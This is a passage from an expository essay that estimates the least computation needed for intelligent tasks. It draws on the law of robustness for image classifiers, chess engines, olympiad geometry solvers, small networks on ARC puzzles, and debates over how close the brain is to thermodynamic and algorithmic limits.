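The theorem requires noise in the labels, because without noise a small, smooth network might fit the data perfectly. It also limits the size of the parameters. Without that limit, a single parameter with enough digits could store a whole dataset, and Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with parameters of unlimited size that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law still holds for two-layer networks without this limit if their neurons compute functions made of straight pieces, as most do. Each such neuron puts a crease in the network's output. Creases in different places can't cancel, so a neuron with a very sharp crease makes the whole function steep. The proven bound is weaker than the original conjecture by a logarithmic factor.

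The most doubtful assumption for photographs is isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions. It holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem allows mixtures of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and concludes that about $n$ parameters may then be enough for a robust fit. The factor of $d$ therefore depends on how natural images are distributed, which nobody has described mathematically.

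Other extensions change the measure of robustness or error. Steepness is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because a classifier outputs a category, and multiplying its internal scores by ten makes them steeper without changing any answer. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. It again finds that a robust fit takes on the order of $nd$ parameters. In its experiments on two sets of small images, wider networks were more robust. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites further versions for other measures of error.

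### How many dimensions a photograph has

Calculating a number for ImageNet requires a value for $d$. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than an image file has values, because neighbouring pixels are closely related, so using the number of values in the file would overstate $d$. For example, if someone photographs a vase on a turntable under a dimmable lamp, only the angle and the brightness change, so the photographs have an effective dimension of two, however many pixels the camera has.

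Bubeck and Sellke first tried the law on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy on deliberately altered digits rose from about 10 percent to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a minimum of 1 to 10 million parameters. The experiments roughly agree, though the network that reached 90 percent is smaller than the predicted minimum.

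For ImageNet, they took 14 million images of about 200,000 values each and guessed that the effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude lower. From this they estimated that a good robust model would need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$, so they suggested that robust models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. They called this discussion highly speculative.

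One published estimate puts ImageNet's effective dimension at only about 40. The choice of images also matters, since AlexNet and the later networks in the table above trained on a subset containing 1.28 million images.

| Assumed dimension | $nd$ for 14 million images | $nd$ for 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (every value in the file) | $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ |
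| 2,000 (a hundredth of that) | $2.8 \times 10^{10}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 40 (the published estimate) | $5.6 \times 10^{8}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{7}$ |

If natural images have a dimension of 40, the networks of 2021 were already large enough. But the theorem may require a higher figure, because images that lie close together behave as if they had more dimensions. Points of dimension $d$ on a sphere of radius $r$ count as having dimension $d/r^2$, so 40 dimensions at a radius of 0.1 would count as 4,000. Applying the theorem would therefore require measuring the spacing of natural images as well as their dimension.

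All these figures also set the theorem's constant to 1, and the proved constant is far less favourable. In the version of the proof with explicit constants, a finite family of functions can have a good chance of containing a fit only if it has at least about

$$e^{\,\epsilon^2 nd / (10^4 c L^2)}$$

members, where $c$ is 1 for normally distributed data. Take $nd = 2.8 \times 10^{10}$, $L = 1$ and a perfect fit to coin-flip labels, so that $\epsilon = 1$. Specifying one member of the family then takes about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If the fit beats the noise by only 0.05, the figure drops to about 10,000 bits. A sharper version for labels with little noise leaves its constant unspecified. A more careful proof could probably do better, but the theorem as it stands doesn't establish a minimum anywhere near $10^{10}$ parameters.

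### Fitting labels and recognising objects

Even with better constants, the law would bound only the number of parameters, which can be a poor guide to the number of operations. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), two of AlexNet's layers take up 164 megabytes, most of the network's storage, but require only 81 million operations, roughly a twentieth of the total.

The law also concerns how closely a network fits its training data, which is different from how well it does the task. Suppose someone labels a million photographs as bright or dark and then flips one label in ten at random. A program that averages the pixels and compares the result with a single threshold does the task perfectly but disagrees with the flipped labels. The law applies only to programs that also reproduce some of the flipped labels, and memorising these errors smoothly is what takes so many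 parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could avoid the law by stopping training once the error falls to the noise level, and that experiments have confirmed early stopping helps. Distillation doesn't avoid the law, because the smaller network is still subject to almost the same bound if it fits the noisy labels.

The robustness of human vision doesn't test the law either. The brain's $10^{14}$ synapses far outnumber the $10^{11}$ parameters at the upper end of Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, so people could satisfy the bound easily. People also don't learn to see by memorising millions of labels, including the wrong ones. If a network with $10^8$ parameters recognised altered photographs as reliably as people do, it would not contradict the theorem, provided it had not learned the wrong labels in its training data.

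## Chess, olympiad geometry and abstract puzzles

Chess programs have a longer performance record than image classifiers or language models. Players' Elo ratings are calculated from their results against one another, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent of the points. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play each other on standard hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Its list goes back to 1984, when the best program was rated 1631 on a 4-megahertz processor.

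### Deep Blue's strength on a home computer

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its purpose-built chips could evaluate 200 million positions per second, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*. At a tournament pace of about three minutes per move, that is $3.6 \times 10^{10}$ positions per move.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 forum post, measured how few positions a later program needs to examine to reach a given rating. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, has a rating of 3302 when it examines 17.5 million positions per move. The post matched it against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, measured the loss in rating, and repeated the halving until the program played like a club player.

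| Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3302 |
| 1,090,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Kasparov's rating in 1997 was 2860, and the post puts Deep Blue at roughly 2900. Stockfish reaches 2900 by examining about 100,000 positions per move, 360,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. The post estimates that a good home computer of 1997 could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level, which the home computer programs actually available reached around 2006, so better software could have replaced about ten years of hardware progress.

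The dates are rough. Old machines had less memory than the experiment allowed, and ratings from games between programs may not match human ratings. But programmers could probably have made Stockfish a few times faster by adapting it to old processors. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse experiment, in which an old program called Rebel 6 ran on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish.

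### Grandmaster play without search

Stockfish's rating falls steeply in the lower half of the table. The fall shows only the limits of one method, which examines many positions and uses little computation on each, so it does not establish that the minimum is near.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess-playing transformer with 270 million parameters, the largest network in the paper. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without evaluating the opponent's replies. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the network makes about 30 evaluations where Stockfish makes 100,000.

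To train the network, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. The network learned from the results of all this search, though it doesn't search when it plays. It can't simply have memorised the evaluations, since it solved 95 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles and only about 1 percent of their starting positions were in its training data.

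In blitz games against people on the website Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it earned only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. The network sometimes failed to make progress in won positions because it rated every winning move equally, so Stockfish chose the move when the network's top five all had estimated chances of winning above 99 percent.

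Examining fewer positions did not reduce the computation. One evaluation takes about $4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP and a whole move about $10^{12}$, assuming two operations per parameter for each of the 79 tokens that describe a position and a move. By the post's benchmarks, Stockfish 8 can examine 100,000 positions in about $3 \times 10^8$ clock cycles of a 2004-era processor. Ruoss and colleagues call their networks impractically slow. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies another network, which plays at grandmaster level after evaluating only the current position, once.

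Carlsmith's estimate implies that a brain performs about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations in three minutes, hundreds of millions of times as many as Stockfish needs for a move at Kasparov's level. Later versions of Stockfish are stronger, so today's best known upper bound is probably lower.

### Chess on larger boards

Complexity theorists have proved an exponential lower bound for a version of chess without relying on any unproved hypothesis. In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete when the board is $n$ by $n$ squares and the length of the game is unlimited (as recounted in *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems*, 2022). This means that a fast program can turn any exponential-time computation into a chess position that White can win exactly when the answer is "yes".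 Some exponential-time computations provably can't be done fast, so no fast program can solve this generalised chess.

However, the theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no bound for the one board size people play on. Ordinary chess has an estimated $10^{50}$ positions, so an impossibly large lookup table like Block's would find the best move in fewer than 200 two-way branchings. The proof also requires a board with enough room for the pieces to represent a computation, and 64 squares are too few.

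Even the generalisation is debatable. In ordinary chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which limits how long a game can last. In 1983 Storer proved that deciding whether White can force a win within a given number of moves is PSPACE-complete when that number is at most polynomial in the board size. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time.

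The number of positions doesn't prove that chess is hard either. In nim, two players take turns removing stones from a heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With 50 heaps of up to nine stones each, nim also has $10^{50}$ positions. But a player can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and checking whether each column contains an even number of 1s, which takes about 200 steps. Most experts doubt that chess has such a simple rule, but no theorem excludes one for the ordinary board. A program also doesn't need to play perfectly to match a person, since no person does.

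### Olympiad geometry on a laptop

In January 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. It combines two programs. One applies fixed rules of geometry until it can deduce nothing new. If this doesn't solve the problem, the other, a language model trained on 100 million computer-generated proofs, adds points and lines to the diagram.

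AlphaGeometry's developers compared it with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, and reported that Wu's method solved ten of the problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and found that the method solved 15.

Wu's method replaces points with coordinates and geometric facts with equations, then uses a form of polynomial division to check whether the conclusion follows. For example, consider the theorem that a triangle has a right angle at $C$ if $C$ lies on a circle whose diameter is the opposite side. Let the ends of the diameter be $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and let $C$ be $(x,y)$. Since $C$ is on the circle, $x^2+y^2-1=0$. The angle at $C$ is a right angle if $(x+1)(x-1)+y^2=0$, which is the same equation, so the division leaves no remainder, which proves the theorem. Olympiad problems lead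 to many more equations and much longer polynomials, but the procedure is still mechanical.

Sinha and colleagues combined Wu's method with the older rule-based techniques and solved 21 problems on an ordinary laptop, allowing five minutes per problem.

| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Average IMO contestant | 15.2 |
| Wu's method alone | 15 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
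| Wu's method and older rule-based techniques | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |

A version of AlphaGeometry whose language model had trained on only 9 million of the 100 million proofs also solved 21 problems. The fully trained version solved four more than a laptop could with a method that required no training.

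Wu's method solved 15 problems, including two that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. It solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds and the other in three minutes. Sinha and colleagues couldn't express four of the remaining problems in the software, and on the others the method ran out of memory within five minutes. The computation it uses therefore varies greatly between problems that are similarly difficult for people.

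The laptop did only part of the task, because Sinha and colleagues translated each problem into the software's language by hand, while a contestant has to understand it from the page. The 30 problems also exclude those that AlphaGeometry's formal language could not express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 54 percent of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and its successor solved 84 percent.

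More general systems have since interpreted the problem statements as well as solving the problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO while working entirely in ordinary language. Each solved five of the six problems, which cover several branches of mathematics.

### A network with seven million parameters

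François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder version of the original set, ARC-AGI-1.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters in two layers. It solved 44.6 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, scored 37.0 and 4.9 percent. Grok 4, with an estimated 1.7 trillion parameters, scored higher, at 66.7 and 16.0 percent.

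TRM starts with a guess and improves it. It stores its current answer and its working as lists of numbers, updates the working six times, then updates the answer once. It does this three times in each of 16 rounds, so it applies the same two layers 336 times.

A thousand puzzles are very little training data, so Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered copies of each by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. Training took about three days on four H100 data-centre chips. The training data included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to their test grids. TRM solves a puzzle by answering all 1,000 altered copies and choosing the most common answer. On hard Sudoku puzzles, doubling the layers and halving the repetitions lowered accuracy from 87 to 80 percent, probably because the larger network overfitted the small training set.

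TRM uses more computation than its parameter count suggests. On a full-size grid of 900 cells, 336 applications of a 7-million-parameter network take about $4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, and 1,000 copies take $4 \times 10^{15}$. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, could write about 30,000 tokens with that much computation.

The count of 7 million parameters also excludes what TRM stores about individual puzzles. In training, TRM learns a separate label, a list of 512 numbers, for every altered copy of every puzzle. The labels for the 960 puzzles used with ARC-AGI-1 could total as many as 490 million numbers, 70 times the size of the network, although solving one puzzle uses only that puzzle's labels.

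Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that these labels are essential. When they replaced each puzzle's label with a wrong or blank one, the score of a published copy of TRM fell from 40 percent to zero, even though the network still received the grids. They suggest that the label may retrieve a small program for that puzzle. TRM was not trained on the test answers, so its score is legitimate, but it can't attempt a new puzzle without first learning a label for it.

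Without voting, the score was 29 percent. Most of the repetition was also unnecessary after training, since stopping the network after the first of its four cycles still gave 38 percent. The best known upper bound on the computation needed for this score was therefore much lower than the computation used in TRM's full procedure.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* soon lowered it further by training another small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model matched TRM's score with about 1/190 of the chip-hours, on a slower chip. Like TRM, it trains on the examples from the puzzles it has to solve and learns a label for each puzzle.

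### What large models cost on the same kind of puzzle

The table gives the total cost of some ARC results. Most figures come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists results from outside developers. Some entries used public puzzles and others used hidden ones, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

| System | Date | Puzzle set | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
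| Language model that writes thousands of programs per puzzle | June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 43% | $40,000 |
| Language model that improves its programs by trial and selection | December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | $2,900 |
| Vakde's small transformer | 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | 44% | $0.67 |
| TRM | 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8% | $252 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,000 |

Vakde's network scored about the same on ARC-AGI-1 as the first entry but cost 60,000 times less. Part of that difference is due to the language model's generality, since it could also write essays and Vakde's network can only fill in grids.

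ARC Prize reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. In December 2026 the best competition entry reached 91.25 percent, and three other teams passed 85 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all the winning programs can run offline, so they don't depend on the large models that companies offer over the internet. A 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69 percent.

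ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that have no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a result that cost $26,000, but large models are getting cheaper too. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a general index at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

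### Many narrow programs or one general system

Stockfish, Wu's method and TRM need little computation partly because each handles only one kind of task. It is disputed whether they are evidence of how much computation a system that handles every kind of task would need.

The narrow programs may reveal very little about the computation that general intelligence requires. A person who plays chess can also read a geometry problem and learn an unfamiliar puzzle in minutes, but the narrow programs relied on people for that part. Sinha and colleagues translated the geometry problems, and Vakde chose a network and a training method to suit coloured grids. The programs' compute figures therefore leave out the computation needed to recognise a new kind of task and work out how to do it, and that might be most of what general intelligence requires.

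The other answer is that a general system can contain narrow ones. Suppose it stores a thousand specialised programs and runs only the one it needs. Its storage is the sum of theirs, but each task takes only the operations needed to choose a program and run it. In chess, it would have to choose only once per game. Large language models are poor at chess when they reason in words, and according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no model was known to have reached competition level that way by April 2026. But a model that can run other programs could use Stockfish.

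General systems can also write the narrow programs themselves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had language models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 percent without any change to its parameters. Such a program takes a large model to write but can then run with very little computation.

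For a fixed list of tasks, the second answer is right, and the upper bounds for narrow programs apply almost unchanged to a general system. But human-level performance also includes learning tasks that nobody has listed, so the computation needed to find a program matters as well as the computation needed to run it. Training TRM took up to $10^{21}$ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at top speed. That is about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles, some 600 times as much as answering one.

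A lower bound on one task would carry over more easily to systems that can do everything a person can. If someone proved that playing chess at Kasparov's level takes at least a certain number of operations per move, any such system would need at least that many to choose a chess move. Nobody has proved a useful bound of this kind for chess, olympiad geometry or ARC puzzles.

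## The human brain and whether it is close to the minimum

Unlike Stockfish or TRM, the brain handles every task that people can do, including tasks nobody has listed. If it used close to the least computation possible, measuring that computation would give forecasters the lower bound they lack.

### What Carlsmith estimated

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) judged that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is required below 10 percent.

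Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the brain's signals. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at each synapse, which gives a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Other methods scale up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina, or compare the brain's internal communication with that of computers.

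Such estimates depend on how much biology a program has to copy, even when the brain and its abilities are the same. Carlsmith lists figures by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for simulating simplified populations of neurons to $10^{43}$ FLOP/s for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules.

Each method gives an upper bound on the minimum computation, since a program that copied the brain's signals closely enough would have the brain's abilities. A cleverer program might not need most of those signals. Carlsmith writes that "none of these methods are direct guides to the minimum possible FLOP/s budget", because the most efficient way to do a task may resemble neither the brain nor current AI.

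Closer study of the brain would not easily settle the matter. Judging how much of a circuit's activity is waste requires knowing what the circuit computes, which is hard to work out. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information.

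### Landauer's principle

Carlsmith based his ceiling on the brain's energy supply. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information produces heat. A memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1 before a computer clears it, but it always holds a 0 afterwards. The laws of physics don't allow two different states to become one, so the difference between them must pass into the surroundings as heat. Open Philanthropy's notes on a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan give the minimum energy for erasing one bit as $kT \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature.

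At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so the number of bits $N$ that it can erase each second is at most

$$N \le \frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}.$$

If the brain erases at least one bit per FLOP's worth of work, $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s would be enough to match it. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. For example, an operation that erases nothing requires no minimum amount of energy, so a brain could in principle exceed this figure by using such operations.

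Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so a fixed energy supply limits how many erasures a machine can perform. It doesn't set a minimum number of erasures, because a machine can waste any amount of energy on each one. If the brain performed $10^{15}$ operations per second, it would spend $2 \times 10^{-14}$ joules on each, about 7 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

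Waste on that scale is plausible. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use $10^5$ to $10^8$ times the thermodynamic minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects figures based on Landauer's principle to substantially overestimate the brain's computation, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its length. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) records a similar view, using the example of the nerve signal for kicking a leg. Even a brain that ran at the thermodynamic minimum might perform far more operations than its tasks require.

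### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell thinks the brain is much closer to the physical limit. In the forum post *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that Landauer's figure is too low for a working computer, because a switch that used so little energy would be wrong half the time. A reliable switch takes about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times as much. At that reliability, he calculates, the signals in the brain's wiring need about 1 watt. Each synapse also does something like a multiplication. Doing this to 8-bit accuracy with an electric current takes about 100,000 charged particles, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10 watts, which would put it within about a factor of ten of the minimum for its size.

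If he is right, engineers can't expect to build hardware that does the brain's operations on far less power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post by the forum user DaemonicSigil, disputes Cannell's calculation. A switch needs a lot of energy to hold a bit reliably, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method takes about 6,000. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

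Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of every bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* lists the narrower claim that the brain is near the best trade-off for practical 10-watt computers. That claim was enough for his argument against the idea, described in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, that an AI could become orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours.

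DaemonicSigil is right about the physics, and Cannell may still be right about the machines that people can build soon. Their disagreement hardly matters for a lower bound on computation, because both are discussing the energy per operation, not the number of operations a task needs. Suppose a chip does each comparison with the least energy that physics allows. Sorting a million numbers by comparing every pair would still take 500 billion comparisons, 25,000 times as many as the roughly 20 million it would take by merging sorted lists.

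Cannell says in his post that he doesn't directly address the efficiency of the brain's software, and in the later debate he called his argument about software "softer and less quantitative". One of that argument's two main parts concerns speed. People can recognise what is in a picture in 0.1 to 1 second, and each stage of processing in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only a dozen to a hundred successive steps. Cannell concludes that the brain's circuits are close to the minimum depth.

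However, depth is the length of the longest chain of steps, and a circuit with shorter chains may need more gates. A simple circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers handles the columns in turn. It has about 320 gates, and a carry may pass through about 130 of them. A faster circuit works on all the columns at once. Its longest chain is about 14 gates, but it has more than 1,000 gates in total. Similarly, a brain that recognises a face in very few steps could be using far more operations than necessary.

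The other part of the argument is that evolution and engineers seem to have converged on the same good solution, because networks trained on natural images develop early layers much like those of the visual cortex. This is fair evidence about the kind of solution, but not about how many operations it needs. The visual cortex is about 18 percent of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. If it did a tenth of the brain's $10^{15}$ operations per second and processed ten images a second, it would use $10^{13}$ operations per image. The small version of ShuffleNet that matched AlexNet uses about $9 \times 10^7$ FLOP per image, some 100,000 times fewer. The cortex also follows movement, judges distance and recognises objects more reliably, but nobody knows how much of the gap those abilities explain.

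Cannell also inferred from language models' scaling trends that rough human parity on benchmarks would take a bit more than $10^{14}$ parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses. That estimate was far too high, at least for exams. The 4-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro is 25,000 times smaller.

### Byrnes's case for a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, shares some of Cannell's respect for how the brain works. When people propose a better design for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better. He expects the large reductions in computation to come from implementing the brain's design without neurons.

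Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, takes the lower figures from Carlsmith's count, $10^{14}$ synapses and one FLOP per spike, which give $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. On one account of what synapses do, a few "and" and "or" operations would reproduce it, which is much less than a FLOP. He then argues that a program using the brain's methods directly would need perhaps 100 times less, and calls $10^{14}$ "a very conservative upper bound". A high-end gaming graphics card of 2023 performs about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer would be enough to run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, once researchers had spent about three years improving a method that was already widely known.

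He argues for the factor of 100 by analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. In a December 2025 update, he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, computers running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine.

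These examples show that copying a machine's parts can take over 100 times as much computation as doing its job. They don't give the ratio for the brain, which could be 3 or a million, and Byrnes says he offers his own figure "without justification".

Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which the graphics card could read through 100 times a second. Readers reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. That exceeds the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, but he kept his overall odds the same.

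Both figures are far below what the brain could hold if, as Cannell assumes, every synapse stored a few bits. One of Byrnes's explanations for the gap is that each small patch of visual cortex has to learn edge detection for itself, while a convolutional network reuses one detector. Reusing the detector saves storage but no operations, since the network still has to apply it at every position.

Cannell objects that storage and operations trade off, so fitting the brain's knowledge into a small memory would greatly increase the computation. He estimates that a 2021 graphics card had enough computing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory, so running one would take about 1,000 cards. Byrnes replies with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which needs about $3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP to process one token. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work and takes 0.3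 seconds per thought, it uses $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, ten times as much. The comparison doesn't suggest that the brain's large storage reduces the number of operations it needs, though it makes the doubtful assumption that a token is roughly equivalent to a thought.

Byrnes's main doubt is that researchers might overlook some principle the brain uses and compensate with brute-force computation. The systems people build would then use more computation, but the minimum would not change.

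### Yudkowsky's old home computer

Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to reduce the computation needed. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo cited the 44-fold saving since AlexNet and asked how much further algorithms could improve on existing hardware. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if people eventually did this on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

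A 286 carries out at most a few million instructions per second, and a home computer of 1995 carried out roughly $10^8$, about one ten-millionth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim, but one can make a case from the limits on evolution. People have done science for only a few centuries, which is too short for the brain to have evolved for it. Cannell himself accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at skills such as multiplying large numbers. A person who spends five minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper uses $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations at Carlsmith's rate, while the schoolbook method needs 100 single-digit multiplications and some additions.

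Differences between people also suggest that the brain has room for improvement. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argues that humans are the least intelligent species able to build a civilisation, because civilisation appeared as soon as one species could build it. The commenter adds that von Neumann far outproduced other people on much the same energy. Carlsmith cites a finding that normal brains differ in size by at most a factor of two, so if one mathematician proves in an hour what takes another 40 hours, the second brain has used far more operations than the proof required.

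All this makes large savings in computation likely for science and mathematics, but it doesn't establish a factor of ten million. In chess, Stockfish plays as well as Deep Blue while examining 360,000 times fewer positions. But Deep Blue was an early human design, and the brain may already be more efficient than that, which would leave less room for improvement.

The objections to Yudkowsky's claim are among the few attempts to argue for a minimum. One reader pointed out that a 286 is too slow for even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. That bound is valid for a machine that must process the whole video, but blind people show that intelligence doesn't require sight. Byrnes objects that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and suspects that the world is too complicated for that to be enough.

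*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post about computers too weak to be dangerous, makes a similar argument about the Commodore 64. A vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit into its 64 kilobytes without compression, even without definitions. Both arguments are about storage, but a program could keep part of its knowledge on a disk, which would slow it down.

### Slow neurons and a short genome

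Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres per second. Both figures are about a million times lower than those for computer chips. Cannell explains the slowness as a way to save energy. By his estimate, a brain running at a gigahertz would use about 10 megawatts, so a brain with a small energy budget does better with a huge memory and a slow clock.

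Byrnes, by contrast, regards the cerebellum, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons, as a massive workaround for slow signals that a chip with fast signals would not need. Both views can be right, because slow neurons may save energy and still force the brain to perform extra operations. A brain with time for only 50 successive steps can't use a method that needs 1,000 small ones, even if that method takes less work in total.

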